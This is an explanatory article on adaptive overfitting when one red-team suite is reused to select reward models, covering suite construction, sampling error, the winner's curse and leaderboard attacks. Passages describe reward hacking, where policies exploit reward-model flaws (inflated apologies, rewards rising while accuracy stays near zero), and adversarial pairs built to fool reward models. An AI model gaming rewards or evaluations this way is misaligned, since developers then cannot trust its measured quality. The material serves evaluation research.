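# Adaptive overfitting when one red-team suite is reused to select reward models

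## Reward models, red-team suites and the selection loop

Adaptive overfitting is a measurement error that builds up when developers repeatedly use the same test data to decide what to build next. Each test result reflects both the model's quality and the quirks of the particular test items, so decisions based on the results are partly based on those quirks. This error can arise when a team develops reward models, which supply the training signal for many language models. The team may score dozens of versions of a reward model on one fixed set of adversarial examples and keep the one that scores best.

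### What a reward model does

A reward model is trained to score the responses of another model, called the policy, which answers users. Developers use the scores to train the policy or to select among its outputs. The reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Developers usually make one by copying a language model and replacing its final layers with a linear layer that has one output, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*.

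A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has judged better. The reward model is right on a pair if it gives the preferred response the higher score. For example, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on 82,000 pairs.

The usual training method rests on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It turns two scores into the probability that response y₁ is the better one:

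P(y₁ better than y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x, y₁)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the first score minus the second. Only the gap between the scores counts, so adding a constant to every score on a prompt changes nothing. Training adjusts the parameters to make the recorded judgments as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all training pairs:

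loss = log(1 + exp(r(x, y_worse) − r(x, y_better)))

When both responses get the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the better response scores two points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore takes the size of the gap into account, while most tests of reward models only count how often the better response scores higher.

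Developers use the finished scores in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, the policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to update the policy. In the *Nemotron-Cascade* recipe, the policy writes eight responses to each prompt and the reward model scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Over about 800 steps, training makes responses with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less so.

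Both uses amount to a search for high scores, which can turn up responses that score well for bad reasons. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, note that a larger N makes the sample more likely to contain a correct answer, but also more likely to contain one that exploits the reward model. In such exploitation, which researchers call reward hacking, length, polish or a confident tone raises the score without improving the answer.

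### What a red-team suite contains

A red-team suite is a fixed set of preference pairs built to make reward models give the worse response the higher score. Pairs that exploit the same weakness form an attack family.

A recent example is RewardHackBench, which Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *HARVE*. It has 1,203 pairs in 13 attack families. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and the good answers. A language model then rewrote each good answer to introduce one specific flaw while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. In one pair, a tenant asks about defences against eviction. The good answer lists them, and the bad one reads much the same but cites a court case that gives no support or does not exist. Other families leave out one element of a legal test, reverse the burden of proof,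 or remove words such as "likely" so that a doubtful conclusion sounds certain. One three-billion-parameter reward model was right on only 21% of the pairs in that last family, compared with 74% on the whole suite.

The two best-known fixed tests for reward models are broader and only partly adversarial. RewardBench (Lambert et al.) has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, in four sections: Chat (358), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431). Random guessing scores 50%. Most items pair a good response with an ordinary bad one, such as working code with buggy code. The items labeled "adversarial" are 319 pairs in Chat Hard, about a tenth of the total, taken from an older test called LLMBar. Some Safety prompts are also trick questions, harmless requests containing words that tend to trigger a refusal.

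*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the adversarial response pairs in LLMBar were built. For the largest group, 134 pairs, the researchers took an instruction and retrieved a similar but distinct one. The better response was a weaker model's answer to the original instruction, and the worse response was a polished answer to the similar one, usually from a stronger source. For other groups, GPT-4 wrote the altered instruction or directly wrote a plausible but unhelpful answer, and the researchers made 46 pairs by hand. They then gave the candidate pairs to four ChatGPT-based evaluators, in both orders, and discarded any pair on which most of the eight verdicts were correct. The remaining pairs were hard for the ChatGPT of 2023 in particular, but they were also hard for reward models. Lambert and colleagues found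 that the reward model Starling-RM-34B was right on 92% of the ordinary hard chat pairs and 31% of the pairs built from similar instructions.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the successor, *RewardBench 2*, harder. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The sixth domain, Ties (102 prompts), has questions with several correct answers. Two of the other five domains contain adversarial material. In Focus (495 prompts), a language model rewrites the user's question slightly, and the wrong responses are answers to the rewritten version, a method borrowed from LLMBar. In Factuality (475 prompts), some of the wrong responses come from models told to insert subtle errors. These errors were easier to catch than the ones models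 make unprompted.

Both tests remain in common use, and *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) reports results on each. Other suites also reuse parts of them. All 419 LLMBar pairs, adversarial and natural, are in RewardBench. The same 419 make up the general-purpose part of RewardHackBench and 43% of the 967 pairs it reserves for testing. A developer who has tuned a reward model against RewardBench has therefore seen results on those pairs before using RewardHackBench.

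### One turn of the loop

A suite can serve as a holdout set, which is data the developer keeps out of training to estimate how a model will do on new data. A candidate is any reward model being considered for selection. Its suite score is the share of suite items it gets right. A query is any evaluation whose result the developer sees.

Suppose a developer trains a reward model for 1,000 steps and saves a copy, or checkpoint, every 50 steps, which gives 20 candidates. The developer scores all 20 on the suite, keeps the best, and looks at where it still fails. If it overrates long answers, the developer might add more training pairs in which the shorter answer is better, or lower the learning rate (the size of each training update). A new run then produces 20 more checkpoints. After ten rounds, the developer has made 200 queries to the same items, and from the second round on, earlier results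 have partly shaped the candidates.

Published work documents the individual steps. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes saving a checkpoint every 50 steps and keeping the one that does best on an ordinary held-out set, not a red-team suite. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports trying different base models and training lengths, then selecting a reward model mainly on RewardBench. *Compass-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training four versions with different learning rates, schedules and numbers of passes through the data, averaging their weights, and making the final choice on RewardBench and in-house tests.

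Malik and colleagues trained about 120 reward models, varying the learning rate, the data mix and the number of passes. In one configuration, the average score on RewardBench 2 was 60.0 after one pass, 63.5 after two and 61.9 after three. After this and similar results, they dropped three-pass training from their remaining experiments. They were studying how training choices affect scores, and nothing suggests that the decision was a bad one. But it illustrates the mechanism, because they used results on a fixed test to decide which models to train later.

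Developers rely on such scores because directly measuring how good a policy each candidate reward model will produce requires a full reinforcement-learning run, which Frick and colleagues call "prohibitively expensive". Each of Malik and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours, while evaluating more than 160 models on RewardBench 2 took about 30 GPU-hours altogether. One run thus used as much compute as some 4,000 evaluations. The scores are an imperfect substitute, partly because in reinforcement learning the reward model judges only the policy's own outputs, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) stresses. But developers will keep using them because they take so little compute, which also makes it easy to accumulate hundreds of queries.

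### How precise is a suite score?

As an example, a reward model with a population accuracy of 80% is tested on a suite of 1,000 independently drawn preference pairs. Population accuracy is the accuracy the model would have on unlimited new items made by the same procedure as the suite, including any filtering step like the one in LLMBar. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) similarly treats the questions in a language-model test as a random sample from a larger, unseen population. The numbers in the example are realistic. One of the reward models that Liu and colleagues tested was right on 79.94% of 967 pairs, and PreferenceHack, a suite from *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), has 920 test items for each of its six kinds of bias.

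Give each pair a 1 if the reward model is right and a 0 if it is wrong. The average is 0.8, and the variance of a single result is

0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

Variances of independent results add up, so the number of correct pairs out of 1,000 has a variance of 160. The suite score is that number divided by 1,000, which divides the variance by 1,000². The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the suite score and the population accuracy:

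standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000) ≈ 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points.

Random variation in which pairs are sampled typically moves the result by 12 or 13 pairs. About 95% of suites of this size would give the reward model a score within 1.96 standard errors of its true score, between 77.5% and 82.5%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many pairs. The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, which is doubtful when many of them belong to one attack family.

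If two checkpoints were scored on separate suites of 1,000 pairs each, the variances would add and the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 1.26, about 1.8 points. But both are scored on the same pairs and largely get the same ones right, so Miller recommends working with the difference on each pair, as does *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025). Pairs that both checkpoints get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. If the two are equally good, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the number of pairs they disagree on, divided by 1,000.

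| Pairs on which only one of the two is right | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed to reach 1.96 standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 320 (errors unrelated) | 1.8 points | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 1.0 point | 2.0 points |
| 40 | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |

Neighbouring checkpoints from one run probably belong near the bottom of the table, and reward models built from different base models higher up. In the middle row, two equally good checkpoints will differ by a point or more about one time in three, so a developer who always keeps the higher scorer is often choosing by luck. Choosing either of two equally good checkpoints does no harm, but the winner's score is likely to be too high.

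Gaps of about this size can determine which model is chosen in practice. In the *Nemotron-Cascade* comparison of base models, the chosen model scored 95.15 on RewardBench and another of the same size scored 94.08. Applying the formula to each section of the test, ignoring the pairing, gives a standard error of roughly 0.7 points for that difference. The gap is then about 1.5 standard errors, which is suggestive but below the usual threshold for significance. A paired analysis would probably reduce the standard error.

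All these calculations assume that the developer chose the reward models before seeing any results from the suite. The best of 20 checkpoints doesn't meet that condition because it was selected using those results, and it may have ranked first partly because the suite's items happened to favor it.

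## What counts as adaptive overfitting

The winning checkpoint's suite score can be misleading for reasons other than luck with the particular pairs. The developer wants to know how often the reward model will be right when it scores a policy's responses, and the pairs in the suite may be easier or harder than the ones it scores in use.

### Selection gap and shift gap

Call the chosen candidate's suite score S and its population accuracy P. Let U be its accuracy in use, meaning the share of pairs it ranks correctly among the responses the policy actually produces. Subtracting P and adding it back splits the total error in two:

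S − U = (S − P) + (P − U)

The selection gap is the suite score minus population accuracy (S − P), and the shift gap is population accuracy minus accuracy in use (P − U). Suppose the chosen reward model scores 84% on the suite of 1,000 pairs, has a population accuracy of 80%, and is right on 74% of the pairs it meets in use. The suite score is then ten points higher than accuracy in use, with four points due to the selection gap and six to the shift gap. Testing the model on a new suite made by the same procedure would, on average, remove the selection gap but not the shift gap.

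Either gap can be negative. A negative shift gap is quite likely with adversarial suites, because their designers look for hard pairs. If the same reward model were right on 90% of the pairs it scored in use, its suite score of 84% would understate its accuracy in use by six points. The suite score would still overstate by four points how well the model resists attacks of the kind in the suite.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) introduced this split in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* to explain why image classifiers did worse on newly collected test images. They worked with error rates and called the two terms the adaptivity gap and the distribution gap. They also needed a term for sampling error because their new test sets were finite. A developer who estimates U from 500 judged pairs needs that term too, because the standard error at 74% accuracy is about two percentage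 points.

The meaning of "adaptive overfitting" varies. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) uses the term for the whole gap between test and population performance that arises when past test results influence the choice of models. But part of that gap appears even when nobody designs anything in response to a result, and that part is much easier to calculate than the rest.

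### The best of a fixed list

If a developer picks a reward model before seeing any suite results, the selection gap is zero on average, with a standard error of 1.3 points. Picking the highest scorer makes the average gap positive, because a high score partly reflects good luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) lists several definitions of the winner's curse in use, some of which compare the winner's estimate with the best true value among all the options. The selection gap corresponds to a different definition, the winner's estimate minus the winner's true value.

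Take 100 candidates, all with a population accuracy of 80%, whose errors on the suite are unrelated. Each suite score is roughly normally distributed around 80% with a standard error of 1.26 points. The chance that one score lies less than 2.46 standard errors above the mean is 0.993. The chance that all 100 do is 0.993 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about one half. So the top score is as likely as not to be at least 2.46 standard errors too high, and its average excess is 2.51 standard errors:

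2.51 × 1.26 ≈ 3.2 percentage points.

The developer would see a best score of about 83.2% and have a reward model that is right 80% of the time.

| Equally good candidates | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | In points, on 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.1 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds less than a point, but cutting the suite from 1,000 pairs to 250 would double every figure in the last column.

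Real candidates differ in quality, which reduces the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for this case. If the population accuracies of the 100 candidates have a standard deviation of 1.26 points, the same as the standard error, the winner scores on average 4.5 points above the typical candidate. Half of that lead is a real difference in accuracy, so choosing by suite score is still worthwhile. The rest is luck, which makes the winning score about 2.2 points too high.

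Real candidates also tend to fail on the same pairs, and luck they all share doesn't affect which one wins. If any two of the 100 equally good candidates disagree on only 40 pairs, the average excess falls from 3.2 points to 1.1. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proves more generally that similarity limits overfitting, even for a list of candidates fixed in advance.

Both effects probably influence public leaderboards. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a programming test with 500 tasks. Two of the 173 models shared the lead at 79.2%. If the models were equally good and their errors unrelated, the calculation above would give an excess of about 4.9 points. Xu and colleagues estimated it at 0.9 points by resampling the tasks. Their estimates across 14 benchmarks ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. They also note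 that keeping a test private doesn't help, because the excess comes from sampling noise and arises even if no developer has seen a result.

### When results shape the next candidates

In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) illustrate the difference with two imaginary analysts with the same data on weight loss and 2,000 genes. Alice decides in advance which weight change to study, computes its correlation with every gene and reports the highest, so her result suffers from the winner's curse. Bob first looks at average gene activity at each time point and picks the interval where it changes most. He then drops the less active half of the genes and reports the highest correlation among the rest. His bias is harder to work out because each step depends on the results of the one before.

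A developer who trains new reward models in response to suite results is in Bob's position. Adaptive overfitting is the part of the selection gap that arises because the new models depend on earlier suite results. Duda and Hart's 1973 textbook, quoted in the 2021 textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, described the problem as a form of "training on the testing data".

A small calculation shows how adaptivity can add to the winner's curse. Suppose a developer has ten possible changes to the training data, none of which affects population accuracy. Each change alters the results on a different 40 suite pairs, with gains and losses equally likely, so it moves the suite score at random with a standard deviation of 0.63 points. A developer who tests each change separately and keeps the best one gets a score about 1.0 point too high.

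Now suppose the developer combines every change that raised the score. Each change adds 0.25 points on average, counting the rejected ones as zero, so the combined model's score is about 2.5 points too high. The developer ran the same ten tests but used the results to choose one of 1,024 possible combinations, and nearly all of the lucky gains in that combination add up. Real changes overlap, so a later one may cancel an earlier one's lucky gain, and the total would usually be smaller.

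Hu and Tang measured how overfitting builds up in a related setting, where language models rewrote their own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, a model proposed four rewrites, and the program adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small, reused set of test items. They also scored the instructions on 600 separate items. Across 32 runs for each set size, the final score was too high by 13 to 20 points with 16 reused items, depending on the task and model, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

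Their data also allow a rough comparison between one round and many. For rewrites adopted in the first round, before the items had informed any earlier decision, gains were overstated by an average of 9.1 points with 16 items and 3.2 points with 64. After 11 to 20 rounds, the overstatement had reached 13.6 points with 16 items and 7.2 points with 64. Adaptivity can't explain all of that growth, since choosing among 80 rewrites listed in advance would also produce a bigger winner's curse than choosing among four. What Hu and Tang call lock-in may also limit the growth. An instruction adopted partly by luck has an inflated score, which makes it harder for later rewrites to replace it. Hu and Tang did not isolate this effect.

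An inflated score can still reflect some real improvement. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a program that improves instructions automatically, with 16 reused items. On a question-classification task, it appeared to improve accuracy by 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. On a set of banking queries, the apparent gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2, too small to distinguish from zero. A developer could not have known from the apparent gains alone on which task GEPA had made real progress.

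Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, describe such loops as "adaptive benchmarking" because the test items become part of the search. They distinguish the score of the candidate that happened to win from the performance to expect on new data if someone reran the whole search and used whatever it returned. A developer deciding whether to deploy a particular reward model needs that model's population accuracy. The expected performance of the whole search matters more to a developer comparing two ways of building reward models.

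### Contamination and reward overoptimization

Contamination means that suite items, or close copies of them, are in the training data. It can inflate a score even when the developer tests only one candidate, once. This inflation still appears in S − P, and Recht and colleagues treat training directly on the test set as the extreme case of their adaptivity gap. Unlike adaptive overfitting, however, contamination can be remedied by searching the training data for copies and deleting them. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that Skywork removed 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. Adaptive overfitting leaves no such copies, because the suite influences the developer's choices of data mix, learning rate and checkpoint.

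Reward overoptimization happens later, when a policy trained against the finished reward model learns to exploit its flaws. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy apologised more and more until training collapsed. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested reward models that grade the steps of a solution. In one run, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy stayed near zero. In another, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%.

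In both adaptive overfitting and overoptimization, optimization exploits errors in an imperfect measure. Adaptive overfitting occurs when the developer optimizes reward models against the suite, and overoptimization occurs when training optimizes the policy against the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between reward and true quality tends to widen as optimization of the policy gets stronger. True quality need not decline, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the outcome depends on whether the errors favor particular kinds of response.

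In the identity, overoptimization lowers U without changing S or P, because the policy produces more and more of the responses that the reward model gets wrong. A reward model can therefore have no selection gap and still be easy to exploit.

### What each kind of result gives away

How much a developer can adapt to a suite depends on which results each evaluation returns. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) reviews a body of theory whose common principle is that limiting the information earlier analyses reveal also limits the bias of later ones. Information can be counted in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The table gives upper limits on the bits revealed in one round with 20 candidates, assuming the 1,000 pairs form ten attack families of 100.

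| What the developer sees | Possible results | Upper limit for the round |
|---|---|---|
| Which checkpoint won | 20 | 4.3 bits |
| Each candidate's score | 1,001 per candidate | about 200 bits |
| Each candidate's score in each attack family | 101 per family and candidate | about 1,300 bits |
| The items each candidate got wrong | right or wrong for every item and candidate | 20,000 bits |

The true amounts are much lower, because similar checkpoints get mostly the same pairs right and a developer could predict many of the results. The order stays the same, because each kind of result can be computed from the one below it in the table. A developer who reads the misclassified pairs also learns their wording, which the count does not include.

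Russo and Zou express this principle as a formula. If each score has standard error σ, the average selection gap is at most σ√(2I), where I measures, in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats), how strongly the final choice depends on the noise in the scores. For the best of 100 equally good candidates with independent errors, I is the natural logarithm of 100, or 4.6. The limit is then 3.8 points, not far above the 3.2 calculated directly.

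This formula counts only information about noise, which complicates the ranking. A list of misclassified pairs shows the developer both real weaknesses of the reward model and accidents of the sample. It is the most useful result for improving the model, but it also allows the closest fit to the suite. The list causes no bias if the developer never acts on it.

### Four cases

Scoring 200 checkpoints of one training run once each and picking the best produces a winner's curse but not adaptive overfitting, because the developer fixed the run before seeing any results. If the checkpoints were equally good and their errors were unrelated, the best score would be 3.5 points too high on average. If any two checkpoints disagreed on only 40 pairs, it would be 1.2 points too high. Scoring checkpoints during training and stopping when the score drops wouldn't raise the average inflation above these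 figures, because the developer would still be choosing from the same 200 models. The selection would become adaptive if the developer used the scores to choose settings for a second run.

In the earlier example of ten rounds with 20 checkpoints each, suppose the developer changes the data mix between rounds using only total scores, without looking at individual items. Adaptive overfitting can still arise, though it may be small. If the suite score rises from 80% to 88% and population accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, five points are real progress and three are a selection gap. A fresh suite would measure the three-point gap but could not show how much of it came from adaptivity and how much from the winner's curse. Separating the two would require knowing how the best of 200 candidates would have scored if the developer had fixed all ten data mixes at the start.

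**New training data retrieved because it resembles misclassified test items.** In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe retrieving data this way in a loop, which they ran eight times to build training data for a family of reward models. They began with a large pool of public preference pairs with unchecked labels. Human annotators verified some pairs to form a "gold" set for validation, and language models labeled others to form a "silver" set for training.

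In each iteration the team trained a reward model on the silver set and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the gold set. They then searched the unchecked pool for pairs similar to the gold pairs, taking more for those the checkpoint handled worse. They took up to eight new pairs for each gold pair it misclassified. For a gold pair it got right, they took fewer the more confident it was, with four if it gave the better response a probability of 0.6 and one if it gave 0.9. A group of language models labeled the new pairs, with similar gold pairs and their human labels in the prompt as examples. The team added the labeled pairs to the silver set before the next iteration.

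The gold set thus affected the reward model through the choice of checkpoint, the choice of new training pairs, and the examples used to label those pairs. The search for new pairs used item-level errors, the most revealing kind of result in the table. Accuracy on the gold set is therefore likely to overstate accuracy on new pairs of the same kind. The loop also risks contamination, because a similarity search can return near-copies of gold pairs, which are leaked test items, along with pairs that share only a topic and a type of difficulty with a gold pair, which are legitimate training data.

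This case is milder than repeated use of a fixed suite for several reasons. The gold set was internal, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues did not use it for their headline results. It also grew as annotators verified more pairs, and the new pairs had played no part in earlier decisions. After each iteration, the team checked the model on a separate human-labeled set and did not use those scores to guide the loop. If the two sets were built alike, the difference in accuracy between them would estimate the selection gap. The gains also extended to seven public benchmarks, on which the main eight-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model in the comparison. However, the final training data also included millions of pairs from a later, automatic stage.

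A suite can overstate a reward model's accuracy in use without being overfitted, if it omits an attack that appears during training. Suppose a developer scores one reward model, once, on a sealed suite, and both its score and its population accuracy are 80%. The suite contains no pairs in which the worse response apologises at length. During training, the reward model gives apologies high scores, so the policy produces more of them, until they appear in 30% of the pairs the reward model judges. If it is right on 20% of those pairs and 80% of the rest, its accuracy in use is 62%. The selection gap, between suite score and population accuracy, is zero, and the shift gap, between population accuracy and accuracy in use, is 18 points.

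A top benchmark score does not protect against such omissions. *One Bias After Another* (2026) studies persistent biases in five reward models, one of which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. Limiting the number of queries or hiding item-level results would not help the developer in this example. The suite needs pairs from the missing attack family, but adding them changes the population it represents, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

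## How far reuse can mislead in the worst case

The average excesses calculated so far depend on how good the candidates are and how much their errors overlap. A developer who knows neither can still look for a limit that holds for any candidates.

### A guarantee for candidates fixed in advance

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of n independent results lands far from its expected value. For one reward model chosen before the test, with suite score S and population accuracy P, it gives

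chance that S and P differ by more than ε ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The union bound extends this to a whole list. The chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so for k candidates the right-hand side is multiplied by k. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, combine the two steps in this way:

chance that any of the k scores is off by more than ε ≤ 2k exp(−2nε²).

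For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε. With 100 candidates and 1,000 pairs,

ε = √(ln(2 × 100 / 0.05) / (2 × 1000)) = √(8.29 / 2000) ≈ 0.064.

With 95% confidence, all 100 suite scores, including the winner's, are within 6.4 percentage points of their population accuracies. This holds even if the candidates' errors are correlated, because the union bound does not require independence.

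The limit from Hoeffding's inequality is cautious. In the earlier example of 100 equally good candidates with unrelated errors, the winner's score was 3.2 points too high on average, and it would be more than about 4 points too high only one time in twenty. The inequality gives a larger figure partly because it also covers models near 50% accuracy, whose scores vary most.

The number of candidates has little effect on the limit because it enters only through a logarithm. With a suite of 1,000 pairs, the limit is 4.3 points for one candidate, 7.3 for 1,000 and 9.4 for a million. If the developer fixed the list of candidates in advance, the suite could be reused for a very long time.

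### Counting the candidates that might have been tested

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a reward model chosen without looking at the suite. It does not directly apply to a candidate shaped by earlier suite results, because that candidate's score is no longer an average of 1,000 independent results.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* rescues the argument by listing every candidate that the developer might have tested. Assume the developer follows a fixed rule for what to train next after any sequence of scores. The first candidate is always the same. A score on 1,000 pairs has 1,001 possible values, so there are up to 1,001 possible second candidates, 1,001² possible third candidates, and 1,001¹⁰⁰ possible candidates after 100 scores. These possibilities form a branching tree, and the tree depends only on the rule. It would be the same whichever 1,000 pairs had been drawn,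 so it counts as a list fixed in advance, and the earlier formula applies to it:

ε = √((ln 40 + 100 × ln 1001) / 2000) = √(694.6 / 2000) ≈ 0.59.

A limit of 59 points is too wide to be useful, because a reward model that scored 80% could have a population accuracy anywhere from 21% to 100%. After only ten adaptive queries, the limit is already 19 points. Bringing it back to 6.4 points after 100 queries would require a suite of about 144,000 pairs.

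The limit is large mainly because the tree has 1,001 branches at each step, so coarser feedback lowers it by making the tree smaller. If the developer who runs ten rounds with 20 checkpoints each learns only which checkpoint won each round, the tree holds about 20¹⁰ candidates and the limit is 13 points, compared with 6.7 points for 200 candidates fixed in advance. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, note that this kind of counting works for any feedback that conveys a limited number of bits. Mechanisms that deliberately limit feedback rely on the same idea.

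A large upper limit doesn't prove that large errors can happen, though. The counting might simply be crude.

### A majority vote among guessers

Blum and Hardt show with a simple attack that large errors can happen. They describe it for competitions in which participants submit lists of labels, but it carries over to reward models:

1. Build 100 reward models that guess. Each computes a response's score from its text in an arbitrary but repeatable way, so its preference between two responses is as good as a coin toss.
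2. Score all of them on the suite.
3. If a model scores below 50%, reverse all its preferences, so that it scores above 50%.
4. Build a final reward model that prefers whichever response most of the 100 prefer.

In the original version, the attacker discards the guessers that score below 50%. Reversing their guesses instead uses every query and raises the final scores below from about 57% and 71% to 60% and 79%.

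A guesser's suite score has a standard error of √(0.25/1000), or 1.58 points. For a normal distribution, the average distance from the mean is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard errors, which is 1.26 points here. After the reversals, the guessers are therefore right on an average of 51.26% of the suite's pairs.

That advantage is tiny, but it accumulates across votes. With 100 guessers, the expected number of correct votes on any one pair is 51.26, with a standard deviation of 5. This is a quarter of a standard deviation above half, so the majority is right with probability 0.60. With 1,000 guessers, the expected number is 512.6 and the standard deviation is 15.8. The lead grows to 0.8 standard deviations, and the majority is right with probability 0.79.

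On new pairs, the reversed guessers are still right only half the time, and so is their majority vote. Population accuracy therefore stays at 50%, and the selection gap is 10 points after 100 queries and 29 points after 1,000. In general, the suite score is about Φ(√(2k/πn)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. When k is small compared with n, the gap is close to √(k/n)/π.

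| Queries on 1,000 pairs | Best single guesser, on average | Majority vote | Vote weighted by score | Population accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4% | 53% | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 60% | 62% | 50% |
| 200 | 54.3% | 64% | 67% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 79% | 84% | 50% |

Feldman and colleagues refined the majority vote by giving a guesser's vote more weight the further its score was from 50%. In their simulations with random binary labels, this weighted vote did better than the plain majority vote.

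The attacker can build all 100 guessers before seeing any scores. Only the final vote depends on the results, so the attack needs just one adaptive step. Combining every data change that happened to raise the suite score works the same way.

The plain majority vote also uses only one bit of each score, whether it was above or below 50%. A tree with two branches at each step has 2¹⁰⁰ endpoints after 100 queries, for which the formula gives a limit of 19 points. The attack reaches 10 points, so for this kind of feedback the counting argument overstates the worst case by at most a factor of about two.

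An attacker who sees exact scores can do more. With the pairs but not the answers, they can change one preference at a time and check whether the score rises or falls by a tenth of a point. After 1,001 queries, they know every answer and can score 100% on the suite. Fewer queries are enough if each is designed to test several preferences at once. For two-way labels, a number of queries proportional to n/log n is enough to recover all n labels, a result Feldman and colleagues trace to Erdős and Rényi (1963).

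Blum and Hardt also ran the attack. They drew 12,000 random labels and used 4,000 of them to compute a public leaderboard like the one on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The leaderboard score rose steadily with more submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. Rounding scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle did, made no difference. Their analysis shows that the attack still works when the organiser rounds scores to the nearest 1/√n, which is about three percentage points on a suite of 1,000 pairs.

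### Limits on any method of answering

The vote exploits a suite that returns its raw scores. Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that no practical method, including adding noise or withholding some results, can in general keep the answers accurate for an unlimited number of queries.

In the setting Hardt and Ullman studied, a data holder has n random items from a population. An analyst repeatedly asks what share of the population has some property, and may choose each question based on earlier answers. For example, a reward model's population accuracy is the share of pairs in the population that it gets right. If the analyst fixes the questions in advance, simple averages over the n items stay accurate for a number of questions that grows almost exponentially with n. Hardt and Ullman showed that when the questions are adaptive,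 no computationally efficient method stays accurate for more than about n³ of them.

*Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) brought the number down to the order of n². This is the best possible result up to logarithmic factors, because Dwork and colleagues had already found an efficient method that answers about n² adaptive questions accurately. Beyond that point, for answers on a scale from −1 to 1, the theorem rules out keeping the error below 0.99 on even a little more than half of the questions.

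In both proofs, the analyst works out which items the data holder has by using fingerprinting codes, which computer scientists devised for watermarking films and software. Each buyer's copy carries a different pattern of marks, arranged so that an illegal copy pieced together by several buyers can still be traced to at least one of them. In the proofs, the items in the sample correspond to the colluding buyers. Each question assigns a mark to every item in the population, and accurate answers gradually reveal which items they are based on. The analyst leaves those items out of later questions. After identifying nearly the whole sample, the analyst can ask questions on which it no longer resembles the population. Hardt and Ullman's analyst asks about n² questions to identify each of nearly n items, or about n³ in total. Steinke and Ullman's version identifies the whole sample with about n²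 questions in total.

The first of the theorems' three assumptions is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers accept this, and the proofs need it to encrypt each question so that the data holder can read only the marks on its own items. Without this assumption, the result still holds if each item is described by enough separate features (on the order of n² in Steinke and Ullman's version), even for a data holder with unlimited computing power. Hardt and Ullman's result also holds without cryptography for methods that use only a question's result on the sample, such as an ordinary suite score.

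The second assumption is that the number of possible items is much larger than n, which easily holds for free-text preference pairs.

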